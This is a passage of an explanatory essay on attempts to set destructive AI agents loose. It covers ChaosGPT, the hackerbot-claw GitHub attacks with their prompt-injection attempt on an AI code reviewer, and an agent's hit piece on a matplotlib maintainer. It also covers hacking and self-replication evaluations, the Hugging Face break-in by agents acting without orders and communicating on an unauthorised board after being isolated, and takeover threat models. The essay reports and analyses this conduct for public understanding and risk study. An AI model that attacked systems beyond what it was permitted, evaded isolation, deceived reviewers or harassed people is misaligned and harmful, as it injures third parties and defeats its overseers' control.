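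Hostility to humans was also an easy way to get attention. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma" (karma is the site's popularity score) under the slogan "No more humans". They all came from accounts that posted at very irregular times, and they look like ordinary spam. The excitement didn't last long. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports that the number of new active agents fell to a few tens a day.

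### hackerbot-claw

The next case caused real damage, although it is unclear how much of that damage an agent caused. On 20 February 2026, somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Over the next ten days or so, the account attacked at least seven public software projects. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and asked for donations in cryptocurrency.

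Many projects on GitHub run automatic checks whenever an outsider proposes a change. If a project has set up these checks carelessly, an outsider can get their own code to run with some of the project's permissions, and hackerbot-claw went looking for projects like that. The fullest account is by Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, who co-founded StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against this kind of attack. The outcomes varied:

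| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of resources for Go programmers | Code ran, and the account stole a credential |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Code ran |
| A Microsoft project | Code probably ran |
| A Datadog project | Code probably ran; the company deployed fixes within nine hours |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Attack began, but failed on a technical error |
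| Ambient Code's platform | An AI reviewer refused to cooperate |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Attackers took over the project, but sources dispute who they were |

Sharma's own totals range from at least four successful targets to at least six, partly because the post grew as more details came in. Two rows are marked "probably" largely because steps that should have taken milliseconds took more than two minutes. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts three projects in which code certainly ran: Trivy and two others, awesome-go and Akri.

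The attack on awesome-go took six attempts over 18 hours, and only the last two worked. The stolen credential would have let its holder change the project's files and approve changes, though Sharma doesn't report anyone using it that way. Each failure left an error message, so the next attempt could fix the problem, whereas ChaosGPT got a clear signal that a step had failed only when the sub-agent refused. Outsiders can't tell whether a model or a person read the error messages.

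The account also tried to trick an AI code reviewer into altering one of the projects and posting a false approval. The reviewer, Claude Code running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and warned the maintainers. The project had limited the reviewer's tools, so if the trick had worked, the reviewer could have posted the false approval but not altered any files. If the profile was truthful, the account was also run by a Claude model, which failed to recruit the reviewer much as ChaosGPT had failed to recruit its own sub-agent.

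The Trivy takeover was by far the most serious event. The attackers made the project private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious add-on for programmers. Sharma blames hackerbot-claw, citing a boastful message posted in the project under that account's name. But ramimac, a website that tracks the Trivy attack, marks the claim as false. It names a different account as the one that stole the crucial credential on 27 February, and quotes a report by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security. Both could be partly right if hackerbot-claw found a security hole that somebody else had already used. Until that is settled, it's better not to attribute the takeover to the agent.

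It is unclear how autonomous hackerbot-claw was. Robinson (2026) calls it an autonomous campaign in the security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Datadog, one of the targets, writes only that the attacker "claimed" to be an AI agent, and Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The evidence for autonomy is mainly the account's own description and activity log, which a human attacker could have written as a joke, as cover, or to attract donations. Sharma stresses that the bot scanned continuously, but ordinary scripts can do that too. No outsider has confirmed which model it used.

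The goal is equally unclear. Nobody has published the operator's instructions, and the profile mentioned research, which is hard to reconcile with stealing credentials. hackerbot-claw therefore meets only some of the criteria for a case like ChaosGPT's. The operator sought an audience and the actions were harmful, but nobody announced a destructive aim.

InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that GitHub removed the account. According to Pillar Security, the campaign is over, its servers are offline and the affected projects have fixed their settings. None of these sources identifies the operator.

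### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Earlier in February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. To deal with a flood of poor contributions from AI agents, the project requires a human who can show they understand any new code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that closing the proposal was "routine" but the agent's response was not.

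The agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh. It had gone through his earlier contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

Much of this happened in public, and Willison (2026) looked at the account at the time. He concluded that it seemed to be running on OpenClaw, with enough autonomy to answer the rejection with a link to its post. For a while nobody claimed the agent, and it kept working on GitHub. Its operator then came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, as Shambaugh describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

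Shambaugh calls the episode a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". That description is right only if the operator had no part in the post, which is hard to establish from outside because an anonymous operator has good reason to blame the agent. Still, the agent's task seems to have been contributing code, and nobody has produced evidence of a destructive goal, so this would be an accident rather than an attempt to set a destructive agent loose.

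MJ Rathbun's post is worth comparing with the other cases because it had a victim. ChaosGPT threatened all of humanity but gave people little reason to worry. The post was about one man, identified by his real name, and his colleagues and future employers could find it. An ordinary agent could write such a post, since it needs only a place to publish and a model that can research a person.

### Why are there so few cases?

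No similar stunt from 2024 or 2025 became nearly as well known as ChaosGPT. Others may have tried, since a run that achieves nothing, or in which the agent refuses at once, leaves little trace.

People may have tired of the joke. In April 2023 AI agents were new, and a video of one searching the web for bombs was enough to make the news. By 2026 a threat to humanity drew attention only if it came with something more, such as a website supposedly full of agents agreeing with it.

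Refusals have probably also made a difference. Leading hosted models such as GPT-5 seem to refuse openly harmful tasks far more often than GPT-3.5 did, so someone who wants to film an AI agent playing a villain now has to work harder with one of them or use an open-weight model. This is much more of a nuisance for a hobbyist making a joke than for someone determined.

As agents become able to do more damage, their operators have more reason to keep attempts secret. ChaosGPT's operator could publish everything because the footage showed nothing to prosecute, but an operator whose agent breaks into a computer would be publishing evidence of a crime. Covert attacks would then become more common, while public stunts would stay rare or harmless. hackerbot-claw is an exception because it worked under its own name, though its operator took care to stay anonymous.

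Agents without a destructive goal have also drawn publicity for misbehaving. In May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported on a simulation in which the company Emergence AI left groups of ten agents in virtual worlds for just over two weeks. Some of the worlds collapsed into theft and violence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which twenty researchers interacted with agents for two weeks, some trying to make the agents fail, and recorded destructive actions among other problems. Neither case resembles ChaosGPT's, because Emergence AI had forbidden theft and violence and the researchers were looking for weaknesses to report.

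Writing about the Emergence AI simulation, Malwarebytes asked what would happen when people released malicious AI bots on purpose. People had already done so with ChaosGPT and, if its profile was accurate, hackerbot-claw, with very different results. The table compares them with the other cases.

| Case | Goal set | Model and tools | Confirmed by outsiders | Done by a person | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
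| Paperclip run, 2023 | As many paperclips as possible | GPT-4 on BabyAGI's forerunner; no means of acting | Nothing independently | Set the goal and reported the result | Produced only text |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Destroy humanity, plus four others | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on AutoGPT; web search, files, perhaps Twitter | The tweets and videos | Wrote the persona, edited the videos, perhaps posted the tweets | Twitter suspended the account |
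| Evil on Moltbook, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown model; could post on Moltbook | The post and its votes | Unknown; perhaps wrote the post | No reported action after the post |
| hackerbot-claw, 2026 | Unknown; profile claimed security research | Claimed Claude Opus 4.5; could run code and use GitHub | Code ran in at least two projects; one stolen credential | Unknown; perhaps directed some or all of it | GitHub removed the account |
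| MJ Rathbun, 2026 (contrast) | Apparently to contribute code | Unconfirmed model on OpenClaw; GitHub and a blog | The rejected proposal and the blog post | Set up the agent; role in the post unclear | Agent apologised; operator came forward anonymously |

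## What could an agent with such a goal do in 2026?

Nobody seems to have published a fair rerun of ChaosGPT on a current model. That would mean giving a 2026 agent the same persona and goals but simulated tools, repeating the run many times and reporting any refusals. The closest experiment is Emergence AI's simulated society, where the outcome depended heavily on the model. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 simulated crimes in 15 days. Agents on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but their world lasted just seven days because they neglected their own survival. None of the agents were told to destroy anything, so the crime counts are a poor guide to what a model would do with ChaosGPT's goals.

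The alternative is to check how much of each cause of the 2023 failure remains. This assumes the model goes along with the goal, which the leading hosted models often don't.

### Planning and reliability

METR's best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which, according to the curve, the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run.

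METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4 with a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 200 times as long. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts were much too low.

Even the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and it was running out of the second kind. Cotra adds that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long they would take people. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic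 model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The 200-fold increase also somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By this estimate, about 40% of the doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came in the easier range.

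METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. METR also doesn't report a horizon for 99% reliability, the kind of reliability that a plan with many steps needs, because measuring it would take many more tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update METR published on 20 November, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered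 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside OpenAI show a similar difference. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The October rates imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real work, far below 16 hours. The two scales aren't quite the same, though, because METR's professionals come to each task with little background, while an OpenAI researcher probably gets more done in an hour on a familiar project.

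Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He has a point about how much agents can do now, but their growth is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI's own success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

A 2026 agent with ChaosGPT's goals would therefore do much better at the parts that resemble software work. It would write programs that run, notice when a command fails, and work far longer without falling into a loop. But it would still get no feedback on whether its strategy was bringing it closer to its goal. Stronger models can also misjudge far simpler aims. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what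 its user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is one commentator's reading of early user reports, but the behavior resembles that of the AutoGPT run that set out to find tax advisers and ended up trying to report them.

Money still limits such an agent, though less than before for anyone willing to pay. At API list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of model time a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A continuous AutoGPT run on GPT-4 would have cost about $216. A hobbyist could afford to run a strong agent for a short time, but probably not for months.

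### Attacks on a simulated network

ChaosGPT's only visible means of acting on the world was posting text. Computer attacks are where this has changed most.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder, and the agent starts without any credentials. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment that no model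 had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If an agent completes a 32-step task in six of ten attempts, and all the steps are equally hard, it gets each step right about 98.4% of the time. At that rate it would finish a 50-step plan about 45% of the time. The estimate is rough, since six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, but AutoGPT in 2023 was far less reliable.

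The simulated networks are easier targets than most companies' real ones. They are small, the agent starts with a foothold inside, and AISI notes that there are no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. An agent that can fail noisily and keep trying has a much better chance than one that a security team can lock out after its first mistake. The testers had also told the models to attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as writing that the model, once "explicitly directed and given network access", could carry out attacks that would take professionals days.

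These hacking skills don't carry over to ChaosGPT's other methods, such as winning followers, which takes persuasion. AISI researchers tested persuasion in experiments with about 77,000 British participants, published in *Science* in December 2025. Conversations with AI models shifted people's political opinions, and the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to a model about ordinary political questions, which is different from being persuaded to help end humanity. An account that openly stated that goal would probably find it no easier to win followers than ChaosGPT did.

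### Running without a provider

In 2023, anyone who wanted an agent that no provider could switch off had to use an open-weight model much weaker than the leading closed ones. But in July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

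If a seven-month lag still held, an open-weight model as good at attacks as the Mythos Preview of April 2026 would have been expected by November. AISI warned against that inference because its estimate covers progress only up to February 2026, before the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint evaluation with its American counterpart, AISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models.

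Most operators who download one of the strongest open-weight models would still have to rent machines to run it, because these models are too large for an ordinary home computer. The rental company can also close an account, but it is less likely to notice misuse because it doesn't normally read what customers ask their own models to do.

A developer can try to make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that anyone who downloads the model has less dangerous ability to recover. In October 2026 AISI reported a test of this method on protein models. The filtering removed the unwanted ability without much harm to the models' other abilities, but further training could restore some of what was removed.

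### An agent that copies itself

ChaosGPT's fifth goal was immortality, which its operator said partly meant copying itself. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, breaks this into smaller skills, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. When AISI used only the hardest version of each, the number fell to 9. The model had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the success rate of leading models on such tasks at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

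That is a large improvement on METR's agents of 2023, none of which could arrange for its own program to restart after a crash. But these scores measure separate tasks, and an agent would have to complete all of them in a row while somebody may be trying to stop it. An agent that uses a hosted model also has no access to the model's files, so it could copy only its scaffold and notes, and every copy would stop when the provider closed the account. An open-weight model removes that obstacle, but the copies would still need computers that somebody would have to pay for.

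### A laboratory trial with novices

The agent could also try to act beyond computers by advising a person who does the physical work. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on work with viruses, some with the help of language models and others with only the internet.

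On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold advantage for the group with models, with a plausible range from a slight disadvantage to a more than twofold advantage.

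The trial is reassuring about untrained people using mid-2025 models. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it shows even less about trained biologists or the models of late 2026. Nobody has published a comparable trial of either. The trial does suggest that good advice was not the main thing novices lacked in 2025. They also needed hands-on practice, which an agent that only produces text can't supply.

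### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation in which people directed Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, which China denied. Anthropic said the attackers got into a small number of the targets. It also said that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign.

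The operators had chosen the targets and wanted particular information, so they could tell whether a step had worked. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They also depended on an American company, which banned their accounts once it had traced them.

Many security researchers doubted how much the AI had done. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other companies could have used to look for the same attackers. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. A model that makes thousands of small requests can do most of the work by volume while people make nearly all the important decisions.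 Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as powerful and itself as vigilant, but it would gain little from inventing a case in which criminals used its product successfully. Skilled people probably did use an agent to speed up real break-ins. How much of the work the agent did without them is much less certain.

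### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI software, which disclosed the attack a few days later. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers had probably been its own agents, which were being tested on their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A news report quoted in the Physics Forums thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'* adds that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that the agents found the weak points much faster than a person could.

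A week after the finding, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that holes were beginning to form in this story too. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test would score them, more than to steal the answers.

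In July, hundreds of agents cooperated on a break-in that none of them had orders to carry out. No destructive goal was involved, so the episode was an accident rather than an attempt like ChaosGPT's. It is relevant here because of its scale, since ChaosGPT had only one sub-agent at a time and couldn't get it to cooperate.

AISI later disclosed a similar case, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people will install. In a separate simulation in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web, which reported the figures, notes that OpenAI's cyber filters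 were switched off for the test, so the figures don't describe what a customer would get.

### From damaged computers to a destroyed humanity

An agent with a destructive goal could now do serious damage to computer systems. It would need a poorly defended target and a strong model that didn't refuse, either an open-weight one or one whose provider's filters it could get around. The theft of a credential in the hackerbot-claw attacks is a small real example, whoever was in control, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a larger one.

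Cyberattacks can be very expensive without coming close to what ChaosGPT's operator asked for. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and shipping lines and hospitals lost the use of their systems for days or weeks. The attack involved no AI agent and didn't threaten any country's survival.

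*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, examines what it would take for an AI to wipe out humanity. The researchers couldn't describe a scenario in which an AI would definitely do so, but they couldn't rule one out. They concluded that an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control important physical systems, be able to keep running without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people well enough to avoid being stopped.

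ChaosGPT had the first of these because its operator typed it in, and no agent tested in public has come close to the rest. The results on simulated networks are relevant to the second, but breaking into a network is far from gaining lasting control of the machinery behind it. The results on self-copying are relevant to the third, but every copy would run on computers that people build, power and repair. So the evidence from 2026 doesn't show a way for an agent with ChaosGPT's goals to destroy humanity. But it is only weak evidence that no way exists, because nobody has tested for one and the measurements that might reveal a growing ability are becoming less reliable.

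### Warnings about 2027

Some well-informed people think this could change very soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several statements from November. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Cotra thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expected that AI systems emerging from such a process could easily overpower human civilisation.

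One concern is that AI will speed up AI research, producing stronger AI that speeds it up further. The newest evidence is a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models. Anthropic withheld the most important data, saying competitors could use it, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

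Most of the disagreement is about whether progress on tasks that a program can check will spread to tasks that need judgement. If it does, the planning limits that held ChaosGPT back could disappear within a few model generations, though a better planner would still have to obtain things that other people guard. If it doesn't, agents may keep getting better at break-ins while remaining poor at pursuing goals as vague as ChaosGPT's. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

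## What do stunts reveal about people who would mean it?

ChaosGPT raised a worry about people, separate from the warnings about what AI systems may be able to do by 2027. Within a week of AutoGPT's release, somebody had told it to destroy humanity, and several writers took this as a sign that once enough people have a powerful agent, one of them will give it the worst possible instruction and mean it.

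### One in a million

Suppose that N people use an agent program, and that each independently has the same small probability p of giving it a goal like ChaosGPT's. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one user in a million would try, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 100,000 users tries, and it is nearly certain that at least one of ten million does. The last column gives the chances if such people are a hundred times rarer.

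| Users | Expected attempts, if one in a million would try | Chance of at least one attempt | Same chance, if one in 100 million would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically 100% | 63% |

If each of N users has a small probability p of attempting something destructive, the chance of at least one attempt depends almost entirely on p × N, the expected number of attempts. A free program can gain users very quickly, so the rarity of bad intentions gives only limited protection.

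Nobody knows p, the share of users who would set a destructive agent loose and mean it, and ChaosGPT gives little basis for estimating it. Suppose, for illustration, that AutoGPT had 100,000 users in its first weeks and that one of them made such an attempt. The natural estimate is one in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in four million to one in 18,000. The estimate also leaves out anyone who tried and published nothing, and it measures willingness to make a video about destroying humanity, which is surely more common than the wish to do it.

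The formula works only if users decide independently, but people copy each other. Suppose the 100,000 users form 10,000 groups of ten friends, and in each group either everyone tries or nobody does. The chance of at least one attempt drops from about 10% to about 1%, but if one person tries, so do nine others.

The conclusion that an attempt is nearly certain also depends on p being fixed, which is a strong assumption. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but with ten million users the chance of an attempt falls to about 50%, because if p is zero nobody would try.

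A catastrophe can also be very unlikely even when several people attempt one. If ten people try and each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that anyone succeeds is about 1%. In 2023 each attempt had practically no chance, so the number of users made no difference. But these chances would probably rise together, because operators share the same few models. A model capable enough for one determined person to succeed might be capable enough for most of the others.

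### The argument in print

In the newsletter that reported ChaosGPT's tweet, the Center for AI Safety argued that if somebody one day builds AIs that can do severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask" for that harm.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it couldn't plan far ahead, hack computers, or survive and spread. They also described who might release a stronger agent. Some would want to cause harm, such as people seeking revenge after losing their livelihoods to automation. Others might mean no harm, such as people who grow attached to a chatbot and demand its freedom, or people who think AI should take humanity's place. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks this succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it.

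This enlarges the pool of candidates, but opinions about the far future and personality traits are both poor predictors of who would act. Hendrycks and colleagues write that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population, which would be 300,000 of ten million users. If one user in a million made an attempt, and every attempt came from this group, only one in 30,000 of its members would have tried.

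The best evidence in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" that somebody would really try to destroy humanity is an attack that didn't involve AI. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people and, by the paper's count, seriously injured 5,800. So the probability that someone would try is above zero, at least for groups. Aum had chemists, money and its own laboratories, but it still fell far short of its aim.

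The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the most careful version of this argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023. He doesn't mention ChaosGPT but cites AutoGPT as proof that people can turn a language model into a goal-driven system. Brains are biological machines, he argues, so computers could in principle match human intelligence. They would then surpass it, because a program can copy itself and pool what all the copies learn. Somebody could give such a system a goal that takes no account of human welfare. Once the method for building one is public, a single person who wants to kill everyone would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

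Bengio thinks people who would set a destructive AI loose in earnest do limited damage today because they are rare and lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes a lot of money and expertise to build, and destroys only one city or region. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give these people the means. He therefore suggests banning systems more powerful than GPT-4 from acting autonomously. He also wants to make such people rarer by reducing poverty and injustice and giving everyone access to education and mental health care.

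The social reforms can still reduce the risk of a successful attempt, even if they barely change the chance that someone tries. With ten million users and p at one in a million, halving p lowers the chance of at least one attempt only from 99.995% to 99.3%. But it also halves the expected number of attempts and, as long as each attempt is unlikely to succeed, roughly halves the chance that any attempt succeeds.

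Bengio's argument is weaker on the step from building a rogue AI to catastrophe, because he says little about defenders. Whoever built the first such system would face everybody else, many of them with AI systems of similar strength.

### Whose misbehaviour was it?

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, interpreted the episode differently. Their report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, discusses ChaosGPT in a chapter about accidents, a few paragraphs after a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users. They grant that ChaosGPT was "perhaps intended as a joke", but conclude that an assistant may seek power in a misaligned way for reasons that come from outside it, in this case from a "malicious user", a description that doesn't fit well with the possibility of a joke.

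*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies it as misuse when a user gives an AI system a harmful goal. The system can then do exactly what its user intends and still do harm.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because whether a system is misaligned depends on whose intentions are considered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. ChaosGPT's main agent did what its operator asked, which OpenAI presumably didn't want, while the sub-agent that talked about peace went against the operator's request in a way OpenAI presumably would have wanted.

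Training a model to follow its user more faithfully should prevent accidents like O'Dell's dinner booking, but it would make an agent like ChaosGPT, whose user gave it destructive goals, more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a claim that AI makes a user more capable needs a baseline. For ChaosGPT, the baseline is a person with a search engine and a Twitter account, who could have done as much in an afternoon.

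### The unilateralist's curse

The Center for AI Safety called ChaosGPT an example of the "unilateralist's curse". The standard account of the idea is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

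In their model, N people consider the same action, and each goes ahead only if they think it would do good overall. Each person's estimate of its value contains a random error. If the action is harmful, p is the chance that one person's error makes it look good. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before.

The errors follow a normal distribution, and the model measures the action's value in standard deviations of those errors. For an action with a true value of −1, each person's chance of going ahead, p, is about 16%, and with five people the chance that at least one does is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues stress that everyone in the model wants the common good and that the harm comes from honest mistakes, not self-interest.

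The newsletter therefore applied the same arithmetic to malicious people instead of well-meaning ones. For well-meaning people, p falls quickly as the action gets worse, because only an enormous error could make it look good. At a true value of −3, the chance that any of the five goes ahead is below 1%. By this reasoning, hardly anyone would conclude by mistake that destroying humanity is a good idea. A malicious person wants the harm and doesn't need to make a mistake to act, so p need not fall at all.

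The remedies change as well. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share what they know, defer to laws or a majority vote, or set themselves a higher bar for acting. In one version of their model, a person who shares the decision with three others should act only if their own estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. These remedies rely on people wanting to do the right thing. Someone who wants to kill everybody has no reason to take a vote, so others have to limit their access to the means or stop them.

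The unilateralist's curse does apply to some of the people around a malicious user. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several research groups, each able to publish an AI system with biological skills. Even if most think publishing is too risky, the least cautious group decides for all of them. An operator who films a destructive agent to warn the public could make the same kind of mistake if the agent turned out to be stronger than expected.

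### How much does a joke prove?

If ChaosGPT's operator was joking, the run is very weak evidence of how many people would set such an agent loose in earnest. Making such a video took only one person with API access who found the idea funny, so somebody would probably have made one whether the world contained many would-be mass murderers or none.

One reply is that sincerity doesn't matter, because a capable agent might carry out a joke as readily as a serious order. thezvi wrote that however stupid an instruction is, it will be among the first things somebody tries. He saw ChaosGPT as at least a partial answer to why an AI would want to destroy humanity, which is that people are going to tell it to.

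This reply works only if people keep joking once the agents are dangerous, and most probably wouldn't, because the joke depended on the agent being incompetent. Few people who would point a toy gun at a friend would do it with a loaded one. The number of jokers should therefore fall as agents improve, though not to zero, since an operator can misjudge how strong an agent is. That mistake is easiest to make in the first week of a new program, which is when ChaosGPT's operator tried the stunt.

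### The people who stay quiet

Public attempts are also a biased sample. Someone who wants an audience publishes, while someone who wants to succeed has good reason not to.

Suppose 1,000 people try to set a destructive AI agent loose, of whom 990 are performing and ten mean it. If half the performers and one of the serious people publish their attempts, the public sees 496 attempts, of which 0.2% are serious, although the true share is 1%. If no serious person publishes, the visible share is zero however many there are. We therefore can't infer from the shortage of public stunts since 2023 that few people are serious, or from a new wave of stunts that many are.

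People who intend mass harm may be fairly open about what they believe but secretive about what they are doing. Aum Shinrikyo's leader preached about a coming Armageddon, but the cult hid its weapons. After it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, the police at first suspected a local resident. Other attackers give themselves away by telling a friend or posting a threat beforehand. ChaosGPT's operator did roughly the opposite of Aum, filming the agent at work while staying anonymous.

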